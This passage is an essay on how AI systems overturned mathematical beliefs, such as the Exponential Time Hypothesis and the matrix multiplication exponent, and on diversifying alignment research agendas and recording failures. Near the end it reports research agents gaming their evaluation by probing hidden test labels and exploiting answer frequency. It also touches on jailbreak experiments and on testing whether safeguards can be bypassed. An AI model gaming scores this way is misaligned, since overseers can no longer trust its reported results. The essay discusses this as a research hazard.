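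Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate cause from selection. If geologists with satellite images adopted AI while those who dig up fossils had too little data to use it, AI papers would cluster around satellite images even if nobody had changed topic. If some fossil hunters instead switched to satellite images so that they could use AI, the range of topics in geology would shrink. Either case could produce the same 4.63 percent. When the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers, the AI users still published more, but that comparison doesn't address topics. Because under 1 percent of the papers used AI, the study also can't show that science as a whole has narrowed.

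Most of the data are from before research agents existed. Generative AI appears only from 2023, and Hao and colleagues call their results for that period preliminary, though consistent with the earlier ones. Support vector machines, an older technique for sorting data into classes, were among the most common methods in the sample. Unlike these tools, an agent can choose a research question, and an agent studying alignment can often produce its own data by running a model. It still needs a way to judge its results, so research by agents could concentrate where benchmarks exist, as research with the earlier tools concentrated where data existed. A better test would be to follow scientists who gained access to research agents at different times and check whether their topics changed afterwards.

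### A hypothesis from 1999

3-SAT is the problem of finding out whether any setting of n switches satisfies every rule in a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and a setting satisfies the rule if at least one of the three is in its named position. Each extra switch doubles the number of possible settings, so ten switches have about a thousand, and a few hundred have more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

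There are faster methods than trying every setting, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that none of them escapes exponential growth. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis states that there is a fixed number c above zero such that every method needs at least about 2^(cn) steps. It stood for 27 years. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted it with a method that takes roughly this many steps:

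2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

The O hides a constant factor. As n grows, log log n / √(log n) shrinks toward zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn however small c is. The theorist Lance Fortnow reports in his Computational Complexity post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the proof came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic soon published a second refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which an internal Claude model had discovered.

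Theorists had known they were relying on an unproved assumption. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in such assumptions, including a stronger version of this one, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. In a draft from about 2024, which appears in the blog's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), his co-blogger Bill Gasarch wrote that one reason to believe similar conjectures was that many people had looked for faster methods and failed. He noted that this was not mathematical evidence. Those failures are evidence about what people can find, and that evidence becomes weaker once a different kind of researcher starts looking.

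The refutation has no practical use yet. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method tries every setting unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. The main effect is on theory, because many papers had proved that some other problem must be hard if the hypothesis is true. For instance, finding k points in a network all connected to each other would take about as long as checking every group of k points. Fortnow points out that such conclusions may still be true, but they have lost this support.

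### The cost of multiplying matrices

The usual way to multiply two n-by-n matrices, or grids of numbers, takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. When his method is applied repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix, doubling n multiplies the work by seven, which lowers the exponent from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.81. Later researchers lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many expected it to eventually reach 2, which would mean that multiplying two matrices takes little longer than writing down their entries.

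In October 2026, OpenAI's AI found a method for multiplying matrices with an exponent of 2.25. In November it proved that no method can have a lower exponent, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying matrices with 10,000 rows takes a trillion operations with the usual method, about three billion with the previous best exponent, and a billion with an exponent of 2.25. People had wrongly expected that an exponent of 2 was possible, but at this size it would have been only ten times faster, taking 100 million operations.

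The lower bound surprised Gasarch more than the faster method had. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), he recalls that after October he expected either a further improvement or a long pause, and that a long pause would have made him suspect 2.25 was optimal. It "never occurred to" him that anyone would prove it. The proof covers methods that add, subtract, multiply and divide whole numbers or other entries. It does not cover Boolean circuits, which work on individual bits, so the old expectation could still be right for them, though Gasarch thinks it more likely that the same limit applies.

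### A flawed proof of a true theorem

Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite symmetries, much as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers, and the classification of finite simple groups lists them. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof in Lean in 24 days.

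The agents' work exposed many errors, most of them minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing conditions. Another 34 departures from the published record were more significant. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that helps show that nothing is missing from the list. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem's 1986 proof depended on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem and the classification are both true, but a necessary part of the argument was wrong for 40 years. Axiom supplied a new proof of the theorem.

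*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that AI agents kept most of the first-generation proof's plan and took another route where the published argument failed. They corrected the reasoning but reached the same conclusion. This approach works well when a field's inherited conclusions are sound, but it would help less if the field had set out to prove the wrong thing.

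### What made correction fast

Each of these beliefs was precise enough for one discovery to overturn it. A single fast method refutes the claim that none exists, and a single counterexample refutes a claim about all groups. Researchers had added a supporting assumption to save the hypothesis about genes for depression, but they could not do that here.

A machine could also check the answer. Fortnow had not verified OpenAI's proof when he wrote, two days after the announcement, that it was safe to treat the hypothesis as false. Human experts still did a lot of work. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the theorist Ryan Williams to lead the effort to understand and verify the result, and that Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the team prepared a clearer one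 before publication. Their help made the proof easier to understand, but the hypothesis would have been false even if they had refused to accept the proof.

The form of the older results also helped. Readers can see exactly what a theorem depends on when it begins "if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true", so when the hypothesis fell, nobody had to work out which of these theorems were affected. Alignment papers seldom state their assumptions so explicitly. If a benchmark for deception turned out to be misleading, someone would have to read every paper that used it and decide how much of each conclusion still held.

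Mechanical checking has a weak point in the translation from ordinary language. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. If someone writes it in Lean using the "natural numbers", the statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this as a meaningful statement, though it would reject any attempted proof. A different translation error might lead Lean to correctly verify a theorem that nobody had meant to prove.

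OpenAI released about 290 theorems with Lean code in October. For around 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the proof written in English. That objection concerns the English proof, since a formal proof can be valid even if the written one is not. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Szeider checked the Lean statement and found that it matches what OpenAI intended, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

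### Which alignment questions share these features

Few alignment questions are as easy to settle, but some come close.

| Question | Could a program settle it? |
|---|---|
| Under precisely stated rules, can an honest AI always win a debate? | Yes, by checking a proof |
| Can any message get past this safeguard? | One successful message proves that it can; failed attempts don't prove that it can't |
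| Does this training method reduce sycophancy on this benchmark? | Yes, apart from chance variation, but only for this benchmark |
| Does weak-to-strong supervision resemble people supervising a more capable AI? | No |
| Is the next AI system scheming? | No |

The question about safeguards is probably the most useful one here. Agents could quickly refute a developer's claim that its safeguard stops every attack, because anyone can rerun a successful attack. Automation may therefore be much faster at showing that confidence in a safety measure is misplaced than at showing that it is justified. A refutation settles the matter in mathematics, but here the developer still has to act on it, because a company can keep using a safeguard that someone has broken.

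The translation problem would be harder for a proof about debate. A mathematician who reads the Lean version of Fermat's theorem can spot the trouble with zero. Omissions in a formal definition of honesty are much harder to spot, because people don't agree on exactly what it should contain. Even with a good definition, people would still have to decide whether real AI systems and real judges fit the stated rules.

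No program can settle the last two questions in the table, so corrections there will probably be as slow as in other sciences that rely on indirect evidence.

### Answers changed more than questions

People had posed all of these problems. Impagliazzo and Paturi stated their hypothesis in 1999, the search for the matrix exponent goes back to 1969, and mathematicians had been working on the classification for decades before language models existed. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts solving 372 major open problems, and that the AI had solved under 10 percent of the problems it was given. The AI worked on problems that mathematicians already considered important, and it used their framing even where the answer they expected turned out to be wrong.

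This fits Hao and colleagues' findings better than it first appears. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI mostly helps people solve known problems and does less to create new ones. If so, a field could correct its answers very quickly while the range of its questions stayed the same or shrank.

A changed answer can also lead people to new questions. Within two days of the refutation, Bernardo Subercaseaux noticed that it implies a faster way to simulate a theoretical computer that can follow many possible computations at once. Theorists now have reason to ask which of the conditional results they can prove another way. So inherited questions can change, though in this example a person noticed what the result implied.

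Inheriting questions from earlier researchers has done little harm in mathematics, since the Exponential Time Hypothesis is worth settling whether it is true or false. A badly framed alignment question is more dangerous, because a company might release an unsafe system relying on a correct answer to it.

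## Keeping several agendas alive and recording failures

Nobody can yet tell which alignment questions are badly framed, but researchers can limit the damage by keeping several agendas going, so that one bad framing doesn't absorb all the effort, and by recording failed attempts, so that later researchers know what went wrong. The case for keeping several agendas rests mostly on mathematical models. On recording failures, there is good evidence from psychology and medicine but much less from AI agents.

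### When dividing the work pays

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) describes an imaginary group of chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can either study X-ray photographs or guess and build toy models. Everyone agrees that a chemist using X-rays is more likely to succeed, so every chemist uses X-rays, and the group still hasn't found the structure. Each chemist chose sensibly, but the group would have done better if some of them had built models.

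The reason is that an extra researcher adds less to a crowded method than to a neglected one. Suppose a method would succeed with probability p if it had unlimited researchers, and that with n researchers it succeeds with probability

p × (1 − e^(−kn))

where k measures how quickly the method responds to extra work. If at most one of two methods can succeed, a group of N researchers does best by putting this many on the more promising one:

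n = N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂) / 2k

If the formula gives more than N, they should all use that method.

If p₁ = 0.6, p₂ = 0.3 and k = 0.05, a group of 100 should put 57 people on the better method and 43 on the other. This gives an 83 percent chance of success, compared with 60 percent if everyone uses the better method. In a group of 13 or fewer, everyone should use the better method. As the group grows, the best division approaches an even split, so a large supply of AI labor strengthens the case for several agendas.

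Dividing the work also protects a group that has misjudged its methods. If these 100 researchers have the two probabilities backwards, they still succeed 81 percent of the time with their division of the work, compared with 30 percent if they all work on the worse method.

But some methods achieve little until enough people work on them. Kitcher also considered methods whose returns grow slowly at first, then quickly, and then level off. The table uses that curve for the same two methods, assuming that each needs 100 researchers to reach its full potential.

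| Researchers available | Chance of success, all on the better method | Chance of success, even split |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30% | 14% |
| 100 | 60% | 45% |
| 150 | 60% | 76% |
| 200 | 60% | 90% |

A small field that spreads itself over many agendas may therefore do worse than one that picks a single agenda and gets it right.

Kitcher argued that ambition helps scientists divide their work. If only one person will get credit for a discovery, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of getting it, some will leave a crowded method for better odds. In the first example, about 72 researchers would choose the better method and 28 the other. That split gives an 81 percent chance of success, close to the best possible.

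AI agents have no careers to advance, so somebody has to assign them to neglected methods. But they are easier to reassign than human scientists, because they need only a new instruction. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, points out that switching methods takes scientists effort, so a field has to plan its division of labor when it trains and hires people.

The model's exact numbers deserve little trust. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon found that slightly weakening two of the model's key assumptions changes its behavior, according to Weisberg's project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*. Kitcher also assumed that people can recognize a correct answer. They may be unable to do so on alignment problems that are hard to grade, and a flawed agenda could then produce a convincing wrong answer before its rival produces a right one.

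### When sharing ends a search too soon

The philosopher Kevin Zollman modeled how a group can lose its variety by sharing results too widely. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model with doctors who choose between two drugs. The doctors know that the old drug works half the time, but not whether the new one works slightly more or slightly less often. Each doctor starts with a random level of confidence in the new drug and prescribes whichever drug she thinks is better. She then updates her confidence using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with.

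Only patients who take the new drug provide new information about it. If all doctors stop prescribing it, they get no more evidence and cannot discover their mistake.

Suppose the new drug really works 51 percent of the time, and the doctors know only that the rate is either 51 or 49 percent. Bayes' rule then gives

new odds = old odds × (0.51 / 0.49)^(successes − failures)

Ana, Ben and Cho are each 60 percent confident that the new drug is better, and all the other doctors prefer the old one. Each of the three tries the new drug on 100 patients. Ana is unlucky and has 41 successes, while Ben has 50 and Cho has 52. If they share their results, they see 143 successes and 157 failures, and their confidence falls to 46 percent, so all three go back to the old drug and nobody tests the new one again.

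If Ben and Cho hear only from each other, they see 102 successes in 200 patients. Their confidence rises to 64 percent and they keep testing. With more patients, they may well establish that the new drug is better, and can then persuade everyone else. In Zollman's simulations, groups that shared less took longer to agree but chose the better option more often.

Rosenstock and colleagues found that this advantage exists only under narrow conditions. They compared groups in which everyone shares with everyone against rings, in which each doctor hears from two neighbors, and ran at least 10,000 simulations for each setting. In Zollman's original model, the better drug worked 50.1 percent of the time. When ten doctors treated 1,000 patients each per round, raising this to 51 percent cut the ring's advantage to less than two percentage points, and at 52.5 percent the advantage disappeared. It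 also shrank as groups grew. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original 50.1 percent, full sharing led to the better drug in 99.12 percent of simulations, and the ring did so in all of them. However, the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for full sharing.

Sharing less helps mainly when good data are scarce, but withholding data then seems counterproductive. Instead of restricting sharing, Rosenstock and colleagues prefer that some researchers keep testing the option that looks worse, or that everyone demand more evidence before dropping it. That advice suits automated research, where Wen and colleagues got the best results by giving every agent all the team's findings. Keeping teams from sharing results might still make sense for a few noisy and expensive tests, such as those that need a newly trained large model.

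The more general claim, that variety helps on hard problems, has better support. Zollman's (2025) review of the field, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, reports that models and experiments have consistently found this benefit, and that variety matters little on easy problems. On some hard problems, a researcher can get stuck on an inferior solution because every small change makes it worse, so it helps if others start from different solutions. In several laboratory experiments on such problems, groups sometimes did better when members saw less of each other's work. But methods that preserve variety also delay agreement, and some can split a group into lasting camps.

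Zollman also notes that people may explore too little, because whoever tries an unpromising option bears the burden while everyone shares the benefit. One company can solve this among its own agents by ordering some of them to explore. The problem remains between companies, since each could leave the exploring to its rivals.

There is less historical evidence that sharing is dangerous than philosophers once thought. Their standard example was stomach ulcers, which are mostly caused by a bacterium. In 1954 a prominent specialist, Eddy Palmer, examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomachs, and his study supposedly led researchers to abandon the bacterial theory for about 30 years. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, analyzed the English-language literature of the decade before Palmer's study and concluded that researchers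 had already largely abandoned the theory. They doubt that clear historical examples of harm from too much sharing will be easy to find.

### Keeping AI-generated ideas apart

In Anthropic's experiments, assigning directions kept one team's ideas varied, and a novelty rule led to less conventional methods. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) tests a system called DivAlign, which instead compares each new idea with those already given to other people. The "Align" in its name refers to how well an idea suits a researcher. The test used profiles of 95 AI researchers in five subfields, none of them AI safety.

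For each researcher, a language model writes five ideas and scores how well each one fits that person's skills and knowledge and how much it would stretch them. DivAlign then chooses one idea per person, using

fit − 0.2 × similarity to the closest idea already chosen

An idea with a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.62. An idea with a fit of 0.77 and a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.67, so DivAlign selects the second.

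When each researcher received the best-fitting idea, the average similarity between an idea and its nearest neighbor was 0.663. DivAlign reduced this to 0.608, and the average fit fell only from 0.774 to 0.773 because most researchers had several suitable ideas to choose from. When Xu and colleagues had a different model score the fit, 64 percent of researchers received a different idea, but the overall results were similar.

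Using a stronger model to write the ideas made them less varied. Replacing Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the nearest-neighbor similarity from 0.663 to 0.689 without DivAlign's penalty, and from 0.608 to 0.620 with it. This comparison covers only one pair of models, but it is a reason not to expect better models alone to solve the problem.

Nobody carried out the ideas, so the study doesn't show that a more varied set leads to more discoveries. Similarity in meaning also doesn't reliably indicate whether ideas share a framing. An idea about medical images and one about robots can rest on the same mistaken assumption, while two ideas about deception may depend on different definitions of it. To guard against a bad framing, someone would have to list the assumptions behind each agenda and choose agendas that don't share them.

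Agents also need to stay varied after they start. In Chen and colleagues' jailbreak experiment, the variety from five different human ideas disappeared within about 20 methods. A supervisor could permanently reserve 50 of every 1,000 agents for agendas that currently look worse, and share their results with everyone. These agents would act like the projects that ignore popularity in the urn models, and would keep producing evidence on the neglected agendas.

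### Money for unlike agendas

Some funders already support a wide range of alignment research. The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, and further contributions had raised its funding to £27 million by February 2026. It offers grants of up to £1 million and tries to attract researchers from other fields, including cryptography, economic theory and cognitive science. This resembles what Azoulay and colleagues saw after eminent scientists died, when newcomers brought in ideas from outside.

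In February 2025, the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million. Most of the areas concerned language models, but one asked for new approaches to aligning superintelligence. An equal split would have given each area about $1.9 million. The foundation later granted Resolution $160 million, about four times the budget for all 21 areas.

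If an agenda needs tens of millions of dollars before it produces anything useful, 21 small programs might achieve less than one large one. If $2 million is enough to show whether an agenda is promising, small grants are a good way to decide which agendas should get large ones. Cheap agents should reduce the funding needed for agendas that rely mostly on labor, but not for those that need very large models.

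### Failures that nobody publishes

Publication bias occurs when positive results are more likely to be published than negative ones. Suppose 20 teams test a useless training method, and each has a 5 percent chance of a false success. On average, one team will get a false success. If only that team publishes, an agent searching the literature will find one success and no failures.

Much publication bias arises before researchers submit anything to a journal. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) followed 221 social science studies run through the same US survey program. Studies with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than those with null results, meaning no detectable effect, and 60 points more likely to be written up.

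A registered report removes most of the incentive to hide a null result, because the journal reviews the question and methods before the researchers collect data and promises to publish whatever they find. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96 percent of the ordinary papers but only 44 percent of the registered reports.

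The format may not explain the whole difference. Many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, and researchers may choose this format for hypotheses they already doubt. But the gap is very large, and medicine shows a similar one. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of 25 after researchers had to register that outcome in advance.

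Supervisors could treat agents in the same way, approving a plan and promising to accept the write-up whatever the result. This would have suited Kirgis and colleagues' agents, which had to submit a paper even when they found nothing worth publishing. It would help unusual agendas less, because reviewers who judge plans in advance can still prefer familiar questions.

### Complete logs of agents' work

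Agents can record failures with almost no extra effort. Wen and colleagues point out that their agents' logs include every negative result and every setting that failed, whereas people usually publish only what worked. They propose using such logs as a searchable record, so that the next researcher doesn't repeat those failures, and as training data for future agents. They did not test either use.

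One experiment suggests that records of failure can help if someone extracts the right lessons from them. In *ReasoningBank* (2025), Ouyang and colleagues gave agents tasks on websites and had them save short lessons from earlier attempts. Adding lessons from failures to those from successes raised the success rate on shopping tasks by about three percentage points. An older method, which saved reusable routines, did slightly worse when it included failures. These tasks were much shorter than research projects and had clear outcomes, so the result may not carry over to research.

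Researchers could test the idea on alignment by giving teams of agents no record, a record of successes, a complete record, or a complete record that wrongly lists some good methods as failures. They would count how often agents repeated dead ends and retried the wrongly listed methods. At the $4 an hour per agent that Chen and colleagues report, 48-hour runs with ten teams of five agents in each condition would cost about $38,000, plus the cost of chips for training.

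Training on logs is also risky because they include successful cheating. Some of Wen and colleagues' agents worked out hidden test labels by submitting both possible answers and seeing which one raised the score. On the math task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so it could do well without the weak teacher. In a log that records only scores, these tricks would look like excellent research. Someone would have to label or remove them before training, and none of the researchers had predicted them.

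### Failures that mislead

A failed attempt may show only that someone ran the experiment badly. Suppose an idea works, but each attempt has a 30 percent chance of failing because of a bug or a bad setting. If three agents try it independently, at least one succeeds 97 percent of the time. If the second and third agents read that the first one failed and move on, the chance falls to 70 percent. Recording failures therefore saves work on bad ideas but loses some good ones. This is a realistic danger for AI agents, since Claude Fable 5.1 gave up on SDPO, a method people had already shown to work.

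Ulcer research had the same problem. Palmer's staining method was unsuitable for detecting the bacteria, and a paper he cited had warned about it. Edward Rosenow had earlier claimed that bacteria spreading from the mouth and other sites caused ulcers. According to Radomski and colleagues, others could not reproduce his results, and this line of research faded well before Palmer's study. Rosenow was right that bacteria could cause ulcers but wrong about which ones and how, so the failure of his theory was weak evidence against other bacterial theories.

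A positive control makes a recorded failure more informative. Palmer could have checked his stain on tissue known to contain the bacteria. Similarly, before an agent reports that a new method fails, it could run a method known to work, using the same code and model. The record should also say how large the test was and which version of the idea it covered.

A negative result from a well-run experiment can still become outdated, as may happen with the reinforcement learning ideas that failed on Wen and colleagues' small models. The researchers add that a method discovered on a large model may fail on a small one if it relies on the large model's abilities.

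Supervisors could have agents retest a random sample of failed methods whenever a much better model appears. If each test takes half an hour on one chip, 50 tests would use only 25 chip-hours. The sample should be random because an agent choosing which methods to retest would probably favor those that resemble methods already known to work.
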